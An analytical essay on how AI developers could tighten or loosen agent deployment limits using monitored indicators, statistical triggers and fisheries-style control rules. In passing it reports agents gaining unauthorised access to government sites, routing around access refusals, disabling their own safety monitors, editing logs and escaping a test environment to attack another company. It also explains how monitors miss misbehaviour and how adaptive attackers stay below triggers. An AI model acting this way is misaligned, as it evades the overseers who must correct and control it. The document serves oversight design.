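| Unauthorised actions | Agents' actions outside their permissions | Tasks, hours or refusals | Within minutes or hours | Harmful actions that the permissions allow |
| Dangerous-capability scores | Test tasks the model completes | All tasks in the test | Before release, and little afterwards | Abilities that the test does not bring out |
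| Monitorability | Known misbehaviour that monitors detect | All known misbehaviour in a test set | With each new model or round of training | Misbehaviour unlike the test cases |

Incident counts depend on what qualifies as an incident, even though they look like the simplest indicator. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that in October 2026 three US agencies published a definition of a control incident for the most advanced systems. The definition covers "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set to define a task or ensure human oversight. Two companies could get different counts from the same events if they disagree about what is significant. The agencies wrote the definition for training and evaluation, so a deployment limit would need a version that covers customers'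 use.

Incidents can also come to light long after they happen. Since late September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has disclosed that its agents gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States, among others. According to The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity, and its search through past data reportedly costs over $500,000 a day. Such a search raises the incident count whether or not the agents are getting worse. Developers can reduce this confusion by recording each incident under the date it occurred and correcting earlier readings, much as fisheries scientists re-estimate past stocks. These corrections still come too late to tighten the limit when the incidents happened.

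Whether successful misuse appears to rise or fall can depend on the denominator. Suppose a developer detects 1,000 attempts in a month to get help with malware, 20 of them successful. It then installs a better detector and finds 5,000 attempts the next month, 30 of them successful. The success rate among known attempts has fallen from 2 percent to 0.6 percent, but the number of known successes has risen by half. Successes per million conversations would also have risen if traffic stayed level, although some of that rise may come from better detection. Neither measure includes successful requests that looked innocent enough to pass both the detector and the safeguard.

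Testing avoids some of this because the testers know which attacks they made. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time. Nobody had tried this attack before, so its measured success rate had been zero. The jump therefore reflects the testers' ingenuity as well as the state of the product. To track changes over time, a developer could repeat a fixed set of attacks every month and report separately what experts find in a fixed number of new working hours.

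### Counting what agents do without permission

Unauthorised actions are probably the best indicator for setting limits on agents, since they occur often enough to count and monitors can detect them quickly. The coding agent's rule is also based on them. In March 2026 OpenAI published results from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents, as SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. Across tens of millions of runs, there were about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. Tens of millions means at least 20 million, so the rate was at most about 5 alerts per 100,000 runs.

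That figure suggests that a developer can routinely calculate such a rate, but it is not yet a baseline for a deployment limit. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, the agents worked for OpenAI's own staff, and an alert is not a confirmed unauthorised action.

OpenAI has since changed the system, so later counts are hard to compare with those from March. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, describes the new system. Probes that use little compute first scan a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. AI reviewers then examine what the probes flag, and further AI investigators can reconstruct a whole case before a person gets an alert. Because the probes may not recognise unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends the reviewers a random 5 percent of the traffic that the probes did not flag.

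The random sample of unflagged traffic serves the same purpose as the research vessel's tows. Probes are aimed at the places where trouble is likely, just as trawlers go where they expect fish, so the number of cases they flag may stay steady while new kinds of misbehaviour spread elsewhere. If reviewers found 3 problems in a random 5 percent of the unflagged traffic, they would estimate about 60 in all of it, with a wide margin of error. A rise in that estimate would be a warning even if the number of flagged cases stayed flat. However, the sample helps only with failures of the probes, because reviewers will still miss misbehaviour they cannot recognise.

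A developer also has to choose a denominator for each indicator, such as tasks or hours worked. If customers begin to give the coding agent two-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks, its unauthorised actions per task may double while its rate per hour stays the same. The hourly rate is better for setting a limit on unattended hours, but it doesn't account for how dangerous the work is. An agent can do more harm in an hour of work on a hospital's records than in an hour of work on a video game.

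Refusals may make a still more useful denominator. The Indian Express describes an agent that was supposed to summarise public data on medical spending. When the Australian Medicare website denied it access by one route, it tried another. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told the newspaper that the system should have treated this as a red flag. A developer could measure the share of refusals that an agent tries to get around. That share can rise before any agent gets past a refusal, which makes it a leading indicator. The measure would need some care, because an agent that tries a second public website after the first one fails is often doing what its user wants.

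Arora's broader point is that a monitor can check only against the boundary somebody has drawn, and many organisations deploy agents without saying clearly what they may do. He names four kinds of behaviour that current monitoring tends to miss:

- slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic
- coordination that becomes visible only across a group of agents
- agents editing their own activity logs
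- agents using a permitted tool for a purpose nobody intended

A count of single actions, each judged separately, is weak against all four.

### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, distinguishes key risk indicators, which measure danger, from key control indicators, which measure protection against it. A dangerous-capability score is a key risk indicator. The share of attacks that safeguards stop is a key control indicator, and so is monitorability, because a monitor offers less protection when it misses more of what agents do.

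Under the framework, developers set risk thresholds and control thresholds in pairs. They start from a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. For each level of the risk indicator, they then work out how good the controls must be to stay within the tolerance. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third.

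As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people a year make a determined attempt to misuse a model, the safeguards fail against 1 percent of them, and one in 1,000 of those who get through causes a disaster. The expected number of disasters is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.1 a year. If a more capable model doubles the chance of disaster to one in 500, the safeguards must fail against no more than 0.5 percent of attempts to keep the risk from rising. If they still fail against 1 percent, the developer could instead restrict access to halve the number of attempts.

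SaferAI observes that few mitigations exist for the most serious AI risks, so in practice developers mainly have to vary the capability of what they build. Once a model is in use, its capability is largely settled, but the developer can still reduce exposure by limiting deployment. If attackers find a way through the safeguards, the developer can tighten that limit within hours, whereas better safeguards may take weeks.

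The arithmetic depends heavily on the guess that one successful misuser in 1,000 causes a disaster. SaferAI suggests surveying experts for such numbers, for example by asking which cybersecurity task a model must be able to do before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rises by ten percentage points. But there are few disasters to check the experts' estimates against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which uses the same two kinds of indicator, recommends building safety margins into the thresholds, like the buffer above a fish stock's limit, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

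For the coding agent, pairing mainly means publishing the detection rate beside the count. If testers plant 100 unauthorised actions and monitors detect 80, the developer can divide the recorded rate by 0.8, so a recorded rate of 2 becomes an estimated 2.5. If detection falls to 40 percent, the estimate rises to 5 and the limit tightens, even though the recorded rate is still 2. The correction assumes that real misbehaviour is as easy to detect as the planted kind, which is doubtful when an agent can recognise a test.

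### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Developers use different capability tests and replace them as models outgrow them, which makes it hard to agree on a common threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a single measure for the whole industry in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, in a text kept out of its training. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

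log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39. The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values mean a better model, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

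Pachocki argues that most of a model's general ability comes from the long first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text, and that later techniques mostly draw this ability out. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 0.91 for GPT-4. He writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to settle open mathematical problems. He expects more such changes between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

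Pachocki acknowledges difficulties in comparing perplexity between developers. They use different data, so their values are not comparable. OpenAI's own figures come from its internal codebase, which other companies can't use. Even on the same text, perplexity depends on how a model divides words into tokens. If a model treats a word as one token with a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. If it treats the same word as two tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, the word is just as likely overall, but the perplexity is 2. Pachocki thinks developers can find transferable comparisons if they agree to be open.

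Perplexity also does not correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki says nobody could have been sure in advance which abilities would appear at which value. New abilities may well appear in his window of 0.68 to 0.70, but a threshold set there would be based on extrapolation.

He also concedes that perplexity leaves out progress made after the first phase of training. Models that reason at length before answering are far more capable, but the reasoning does not lower their perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Anyone limiting AI by perplexity alone would have seen almost no change in those years, though the models improved greatly. Perplexity was hyperstable then, much like the cod boats' catch rate.

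The last difficulty is that some of any text is unpredictable, which sets a floor on the value a model can reach, and no one knows what that floor is. Near it, small improvements in perplexity may go with larger gains in ability, so equal drops may not mean equal increases in danger. If the floor were 0.60 (an invented value), the drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal drop from 0.70 to 0.62 would remove four-fifths.

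Mowshowitz collected mixed reactions. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI has little held-out data. He considers the measure useful even if companies can only compare their own successive models.

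### Can a capability measure worsen?

Pachocki proposes a capability cap, and perplexity seems a reasonable candidate for that purpose if developers combine it with other tests. But it is a poor indicator for a deployment limit. If the weights and test text don't change, perplexity doesn't either, so a limit based on it would stay where it was set at release, whatever customers or attackers did with the model.

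Perplexity falls from one model to the next as developers improve their models, and restricting a model's users does not raise it again. A limit that tightened as capability increased would therefore never loosen. It would reduce the use of each new model until nobody could use the best ones, unless the thresholds rose as safeguards improved.

Another weakness of capability scores in general is that they usually rank models correctly without showing how far apart the models are. A difference of a few points may represent a small advance or a very large one. Discrete levels are therefore safer for these scores than a sloping response function, which needs equal distances on the scale to represent equal differences in capability.

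A model's usable capability can grow after release when people give it better tools or find better ways to prompt it. Perplexity would not show this growth, but a dangerous-capability test repeated every few months with the newest tools could. The test results could therefore worsen even if the model is unchanged, and it could be sensible to restrict deployment in response.

A capability measure is better used to set the reference points for other indicators. A developer might keep the coding agent's lower reference point at 2 for an ordinary model, and halve it for a model that can break into well-defended networks. The developer would then tolerate less misbehaviour from the more capable model, and would check the monitored rate against these reference points to see whether current use is within bounds. OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits on superintelligence takes a similar approach,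 in which monitorability would be the main test for passing the first capability threshold.

### When a reading is missing

Any rule that depends on monitoring needs a policy for when the monitoring fails. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI reports that the episode began during internal evaluations that OpenAI ran without its misalignment monitors. Under a rule that equated an absence of alerts with an absence of problems, these evaluations would have looked safe.

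The main reason to count a missing reading as a bad one is that gaps are seldom random. Fishers, for example, have a reason to underreport, and the official European catch of northern cod outside Canadian waters in 1991 was about 40 percent lower than the estimate from Canadian surveillance. An AI system can also create the gap itself. OpenAI has disclosed cases in which its coding agents switched off or removed monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). If missing readings left the limit unchanged, the worst-behaved agents might keep the most freedom.

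Engineers and fisheries scientists already follow this principle in some cases. In *The Social Responsibility Stack*, Basir (2025) proposes that an AI system hand over to human review or a safe fallback whenever its uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. ICES applies a milder version when it cuts its recommended catch by a standard 20 percent for fish stocks whose state it can't judge.

However, most gaps in monitoring data probably have ordinary causes, such as a full disk or a botched software update. Tightening limits at every monitoring outage would restrict customers needlessly, and operators would soon learn to override the rule. An attacker could also disable the logs to stop other people's agents. Developers might measure less if each new indicator added another way to trigger tighter limits.

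These objections count against treating every gap as the worst possible reading, but not against treating it as somewhat bad. A rule can do this by assuming a rate for the unmonitored tasks:

reading = c × r + (1 − c) × m

Here c is the share of tasks that the developer monitored, r is the rate among them, and m is the assumed rate among the rest. Suppose r is 1 per 100,000 and the rule sets m at 20 per 100,000. With 99 percent of tasks monitored, the reading is 1.19 and the coding agent's limit on unattended time stays at 8 hours. With 90 percent, the reading is 2.9 and the limit drops to 5.6 hours. With 75 percent, it is 5.75 and the agent may not run unattended at all. Small monitoring outages therefore don't reduce the agent's unattended time, but the developer has a strong reason to repair large ones.

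The value of m should depend on why the tasks went unmonitored. If a developer deliberately reviews a random 5 percent of traffic, the rest should resemble the sample, and m can equal r. If the logs failed only for certain kinds of task or certain customers, m should be much higher. The developer should have to show that a gap was harmless, because outsiders can't inspect data that don't exist. If an agent removed its own monitor, the removal should also be counted as an unauthorised action.

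The rule also needs a grace period for when all monitoring stops at once, during which the last reading remains valid. This period should be shorter than the time an agent needs to do serious damage. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, its new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the original breach occurred. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of this result has appeared. If the figures are roughly right, a grace period of a full day would have used up most of the warning time, while two or three hours would have covered many ordinary outages and left more than a day to respond.

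## Where to set the trigger: false alarms, missed warnings and delay

A harvest control rule protects a fish stock only if surveys, assessments and quota changes together happen faster than the stock declines. Measurement is slow in fisheries. An AI developer can count unauthorised actions the day after they happen, but it still needs time to collect enough of them to tell a real deterioration from chance variation.

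### Counting by the day or by the week

The coding agent carries out 200,000 tasks a day and normally takes an average of 2 unauthorised actions a day. The daily count will vary even if nothing about the agent changes. If the actions occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, where the chance of exactly k events is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k! and λ is the average. With λ at 2, about 14 percent of days have no unauthorised actions and about 5 percent have five or more. A rule that cut customers' unattended time whenever the daily count reached five would therefore do so on about 19 days a year, even if the agent had not changed.

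Suppose the true rate doubles to 4 a day, or 2 per 100,000 tasks, which is the agent's lower reference point. One option is to tighten only when a day's count reaches 6. At the normal rate, the chance of that is

1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3 + 4/15) = 1.7 percent

or about six false alarms a year. At the doubled rate the chance is 21 percent. That looks poor, but each new day brings another chance to catch the change. On average the trigger fires after 4.7 days, and it has an 82 percent chance of firing within a week.

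The other option is to count by the week, when the normal total is 14 and the doubled total is 28. A trigger at 23 or more fires falsely in 1.7 percent of normal weeks and catches the doubling in 85 percent of doubled weeks. The weekly trigger is no faster, taking 8.2 days on average even if the doubling begins on the first day of a counting week. But it gives a false alarm once every 60 weeks instead of once every 60 days.

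Customers lose at least 2 hours and 40 minutes of unattended time with each false alarm under the daily trigger, because 6 events make a reading of 3. Each day of delay allows 2 extra unauthorised actions, so about 9 occur before the daily trigger fires and about 16 before the weekly one does. If the extra actions are minor, the weekly trigger is probably the better choice.

These figures are accurate only if unauthorised actions occur independently, which they probably don't. One misconfigured agent may delete several folders in a row. If the actions always came in pairs, averaging one pair a day, the daily trigger would fire falsely on 8 percent of days. Developers can reduce the problem by counting episodes instead of actions, and by basing the trigger on how much past counts varied.

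### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A trigger that is wrong on 1.7 percent of days is almost certain to be wrong at least once in a year. Pooling all the data since launch doesn't solve this. Suppose the developer runs an ordinary significance test on the whole record every morning and tightens the limit the first time the result is significant at the 5 percent level. The 5 percent false alarm rate applies only to a single test at a time fixed beforehand. The pooled result fluctuates by chance, so each additional test raises the probability of at least one false alarm.

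*Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, notes that someone who keeps testing until a result is significant can be certain of eventually getting one, even if there is no effect. Within 10,000 observations, the false alarm rate can be more than twice its stated level. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which respondents' choices were coin flips, and tested the results after every tenth respondent from the 100th to the 2,500th. Conventional tests produced far too many false positives, while tests designed for continuous checking stayed below 5 percent throughout.

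*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) argues that a ban on peeking at interim results can't be enforced, so statisticians should offer methods that remain valid when people peek. Such methods are even more necessary for a deployment limit, because the developer has to keep checking the indicators.

One such method keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each day the developer multiplies the score by the probability of that day's count at a rate of 4, divided by its probability at a rate of 2. For x events this factor is 2^x × e^(−2), so a day with 2 events multiplies the score by 0.54 and a day with 4 events multiplies it by 2.17. If the rate is still the normal 2, the score's expected value stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it will ever reach 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks. Four days in a row with 4 events each would bring the score to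 22 and fire a trigger set at 20.

A related tool is the confidence sequence. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines it as a series of ranges that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value at once. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) develops such ranges for counts of events whose rate varies over time, which would suit an agent that is busier on weekdays. Confidence sequences fit a sloping response function well because a developer could set unattended hours from the upper end of the range. The limit would then be stricter while data are scarce, much like a catch limit with an uncertainty buffer.

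### Running totals that forget good behaviour

The score has a serious flaw for long deployments, because it tends to fall while the rate is normal. After 100 normal days, it would typically be so low that a doubled rate would take about 83 more days to raise it to 20. A cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, fixes this by never letting the total fall below its starting point.

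For the coding agent, the developer could keep a running total, adding each day's count minus 3 and resetting the total to zero whenever it would go negative. The developer would tighten the limit when the total reached 6. Daily counts of 2, 5, 5, 3 and 5 would give totals of 0, 2, 4, 4 and 6, so the trigger would fire on the fifth day even though no single day had 6 events. The total is essentially the logarithm of the score above, with a floor at zero.

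| Trigger | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after a doubling | Wait after a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more in a day | 60 days | 4.7 days | 1 day |
| 8 or more in a day | 2.5 years | 20 days | 1 day |
| 23 or more in a calendar week | 60 weeks | 8.2 days | Up to 7 days |
| Running total of 6 or more | 59 weeks | 6.2 days | 1 day |

The running total has about as few false alarms as the weekly count, detects a doubling two days sooner, and reacts to a sudden jump on the same day. It seems the best of the four for this agent. Unlike the score, it is certain to give a false alarm eventually. This is acceptable because the limit can loosen again, but it would not be if an alarm ended the deployment for good.

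### A guarantee against an attacker who watches the monitor

A trigger tuned to detect a doubling can miss smaller increases. Someone who could provoke the agent into misbehaving might hold the average at 2.8 events a day, below the 3 that the running total subtracts. Singh (2026) considers such attackers in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. He first proves that if an attacker can stay quiet until a system is certified and nobody inspects it afterwards, a better certification test can't rule out later harm. He then works out what continued monitoring can guarantee.

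His monitor covers a fixed number of tasks and records whether each one included a violation. It uses a reference violation rate, which should be at least as high as the system's rate when nobody is attacking it. After every task, the monitor computes a score like the one above for a range of rates above the reference and averages the scores. If the average reaches 20, the deployment ends permanently.

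Singh proves that if the chance of a violation never exceeds the reference rate, the probability of a false stop over the whole deployment is at most 5 percent. He also proves an upper bound on the number of violations beyond what the reference rate would produce. The bound holds whatever the attacker does, even if the attacker can see the monitor's score, and it grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. With a reference rate of 22.5 percent, the bound is about 22 excess violations in 100 tasks and 45 in 400. The best possible attack on 100 tasks produces about 14 excess violations in expectation, or 35 if the monitor tests for only one higher rate.

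In 48 matched deployments of 24 sandboxed tasks each, an attacker who knew the rule and saw the score caused an average of 12.00 violations per deployment without the monitor and 3.81 with it. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 deployments and raised no alarm in 48 comparison runs without an attack. But it also cut the average number of tasks completed from 24.00 to 12.21, so much of the improvement came from doing less work. Violations per completed task fell from 0.50 to 0.31.

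The proof requires trustworthy records and a permanent stop, because a limit that loosened again would give the attacker a new allowance each time. The ceiling is also too high to be useful when violations are rare. With the coding agent's reference rate of 1 in 100,000, Singh's formula allows about 50,000 excess violations in a day's 200,000 tasks. The monitor might still work well in practice at such rates, but the theorem gives little reason to trust it.

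### Catastrophes are too rare to count

Some harms are so serious that even one is unacceptable, so a trigger that fires only after one has occurred fires too late. A record with no such events is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an event has probability p per trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the exact upper limit on p, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small medical trials. When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three.

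The coding agent carries out 73 million tasks a year. If none ends in catastrophe, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than 3 in 73 million per task, or three catastrophes a year. An agent that completed more tasks that year without a catastrophe would have a lower limit per task but the same limit per year. To show with the same confidence that catastrophes happen less than once a century, the developer would need 300 years without one, with an agent that never changed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites US aviation rules that allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once per billion flight-hours. Nobody could verify that by waiting either, since it would take 3 billion flight-hours without a failure.

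*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events" also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked. If monitors detect only 40 percent of events, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 7.5/n. The rule can also mislead in the other direction, because 3/n is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make unobserved side effects of drugs look more common than they are. After 1,000 tasks with no observed unauthorised actions, a new coding agent would have an upper limit of 300 such actions per 100,000 tasks. A deployment rule that treated this limit as a measured rate would ban unattended use of every new agent, however safe.

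Precursors, smaller events that tend to come before a catastrophe, are common enough to count. Suppose one unauthorised action in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe. At 2 unauthorised actions a day, that would mean an average of one catastrophe every 137 years. If the rate of unauthorised actions doubled, the average would become one every 68 years, and the running total would show the change in about six days. Catastrophes themselves would be too rare to reveal it that quickly. But the 1 in 100,000 is a guess, and the count gives no warning of a catastrophe that doesn't begin with an unauthorised action.

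Early warning signs may also be missing where they are most needed. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tracked AI agents step by step to predict when they would break safety rules. In research and communication tasks, all 100 runs ended in a violation, and the monitor usually gave warning three to four steps ahead. Only 2 of 67 code debugging runs and 4 of 90 system administration runs ended in a violation, and the researchers found no state in either task from which a violation was nearly certain to follow. Such states may not exist, or six violations may be too few to find them. Either way, the early warning worked in tasks where violations were so common that nobody would deploy the agent anyway. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists as an open question which monitors can detect drift early enough to contain it.

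### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The guess about precursors matters because a reference point should come from some view of how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold that governments and developers use for advanced AI:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk, so they would use it only to pick out models for closer examination.
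- A capability threshold is something a model can do. It says more about risk than compute does, and developers can test for it.
- A risk threshold is a likelihood of a given harm. It addresses what people really care about, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable.

They recommend that developers set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. All three were designed for decisions such as whether to train or release a model, not for limits that respond to use.

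A developer can derive a reference point from a risk threshold, just as it can derive a capability threshold. If it accepts one catastrophe per century, and one unauthorised action in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe, it can allow 1,000 unauthorised actions a year. That is 2.7 a day, or about 1.4 per 100,000 tasks, so the coding agent's lower reference point of 2 would be too high. The one-in-100,000 figure is a guess, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the reference point is too.

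Under UK nuclear regulation, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. This resembles a response function with two reference points. Some experts at a meeting described in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* doubted that similar thresholds could be set for AI soon, because there have been few incidents to learn from and general-purpose systems have many uses. Others at the meeting replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began discussing thresholds.

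### What the two errors cost

A risk threshold doesn't settle how much evidence the developer needs before tightening. That depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let π be the probability, before seeing the count, that the rate has doubled. After a day with x events, tightening is the cheaper choice in expectation if

2^x × e^(−2) × π / (1 − π) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed deterioration

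Suppose π is 2 percent and a missed deterioration is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The condition then holds when x is above 5.2, so the trigger is 6. For a weekly count, e^(−14) replaces e^(−2), and the same ratio gives a trigger of 23. The two triggers considered earlier therefore reflect the same judgment about how bad each error is. If the two errors were equally bad, the daily trigger would be 9. If a missed deterioration were a hundred times as bad, the daily trigger would be 2, and the limit would tighten on 59 percent of normal days. A developer in that position needs an ordinary limit stricter than 8 hours, rather than a more sensitive trigger.

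How to weigh the harm of a missed warning against that of a false alarm is a value judgment. The OECD's experts said the same of thresholds in general, and warned that putting a number on a threshold can hide the judgment behind it. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, finds that government agencies commonly set acceptable risk levels for nuclear energy, aviation, food and drugs, while AI relies mainly on companies to govern themselves. A company bears the full loss from a false alarm but only part of the harm from a missed deterioration, so a company choosing alone will tend to set the trigger too high.

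Researchers sometimes hide the choice between false alarms and missed warnings in the standard of proof they require. In *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938 and Effects on Biomarkers*, a trial of a probiotic in healthy adults, researchers planned to halt for review if they had 95 percent confidence that side effects exceeded twice their normal rate. Over 1,680 days of observation, the normal rate would produce about 10 fevers, and double that rate would produce about 21. The researchers set the cut-off at 29. If the probiotic had exactly doubled the rate of fever, the final count would have reached 29 only about 6 percent of the time.

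That may be reasonable for mild fevers. For the coding agent, the developer could reverse the burden of proof and keep the 8 hours only while it was 95 percent confident that the rate had less than doubled. It would then tighten the limit at 20 events a week. This rule would produce about four false alarms a year but would miss a doubling in only 5 percent of weeks.

### Any indicator or all of them

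A developer that monitors several indicators must decide how many have to worsen before the limit tightens. Suppose it has six, each with a weekly trigger as good as the one above. If any one of them can tighten the limit, false alarms occur in 9.6 percent of weeks, or about five times a year. If all six must trigger in the same week, there are practically no false alarms. But even if a deterioration doubled every indicator, the developer would catch it in only 38 percent of weeks, and it would never catch a deterioration that affected a single indicator.

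The "any" rule is safer, and developers can limit its false alarms by raising each trigger. To bring the overall false alarm rate back to about 1.7 percent of weeks, the trigger for unauthorised actions would have to rise from 23 to 26. It would then catch a doubling in 67 percent of weeks instead of 85 percent. Each added indicator therefore makes the others less sensitive, which is a reason to leave out weak ones. Singh finds the same problem when evaluators divide a fixed testing budget among more categories, because each category gets fewer trials and a smaller share of the permitted error.

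A compromise is to require any two of the six indicators, which gives false alarms in about 0.4 percent of weeks if they vary independently. They often won't, because one logging fault can raise several counts at once. It is probably best to let indicators of serious harm tighten the limit alone and to require two of the weaker ones. Marín and Chaudhary's controller is stricter, tightening when any single safety margin reaches zero.

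### Reacting faster than the agent acts

The delay includes the time it takes to detect a problem and the time somebody then needs to review the alarm, decide what to do and enforce the new limit. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied safety-engineering methods to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. They worked from public documents, so their findings concern what companies have described, which may differ from what they do.

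They use a delay of about 30 minutes between detection and human review, taken from OpenAI's account of its monitoring. In that time the coding agent would start more than 4,000 tasks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic describe monitoring that happens after an agent's session has ended, so colleagues may already have merged the agent's code when a warning arrives. One hazard Carlucci and colleagues identify is that a correct order to shut down an agent comes too late, because the signal was stuck in a queue or the company's procedure took too long. They also found that the published frameworks name someone who may expand a deployment before a full audit, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it.

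A 30-minute delay hardly matters when deterioration is gradual. At double the normal rate, the agent takes an unauthorised action about every six hours, and the running total takes days to show the change. When deterioration is sudden, as when a group of agents breaks out of a test environment, even 30 minutes may be too long. Indicator-driven limits therefore act quickly enough for slow drift but not for fast attacks. Fast attacks require restrictions already in force when they begin, such as blocked network access or a human check before dangerous commands.

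Replacing the model causes a different kind of delay. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring remains calibrated to the old model. The normal rate of 2 a day would no longer apply, and the developer would need weeks of data to establish a new one. Fisheries scientists seldom face this problem, because a stock remains the same species from one survey to the next. It is sensible to keep each new model on a tighter limit until it has its own record.

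### Behaviour near a known threshold

A published trigger can also change how people behave as the indicator approaches it. On 1 January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers for its stock market. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300 index halted all trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended trading for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that on 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 pm. After the halt it kept falling, and by 1:33 it was down 7 percent and the market closed. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 am, 12 minutes after the opening, and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed.

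The regulator suspended the system starting the next day. Its spokesman said the breakers had not been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). Analysts told Reuters the trigger levels were too low and too close together.

Economists call the suspected mechanism the magnet effect. Investors who fear being locked into their shares sell before the halt, which pushes prices toward the trigger. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility rises sharply as the market nears the threshold, and reports a similar pattern in US data. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, these data covered stock index futures trading from 2013 to 2020. Most of that trading took place on days without a halt, so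 the finding doesn't depend on a few crashes.

The evidence from China is mixed. Jian and colleagues found no increase in volatility or in the chance of a further price fall near the trigger, but sudden price jumps became more likely, which did not happen in a comparison period without circuit breakers. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts added to volatility and delayed the adjustment of prices, whereas *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the two thresholds. This disagreement isn't surprising, since there were only two days of halts to study.

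Users of an AI system could react in a similar way. If customers see the coding agent's rate approaching 2 per 100,000, they may start long unattended jobs before the developer cuts the hours, so the agent would do the most unattended work just as it became less reliable. An attacker who has found a way past the safeguards would also have a reason to hurry. The feedback loop is weaker than in a stock market, where extra selling lowers the price, because extra tasks alone wouldn't raise a rate measured per task. But if the trigger is a raw count, such as 6 events a day, each extra task would make reaching it more likely.

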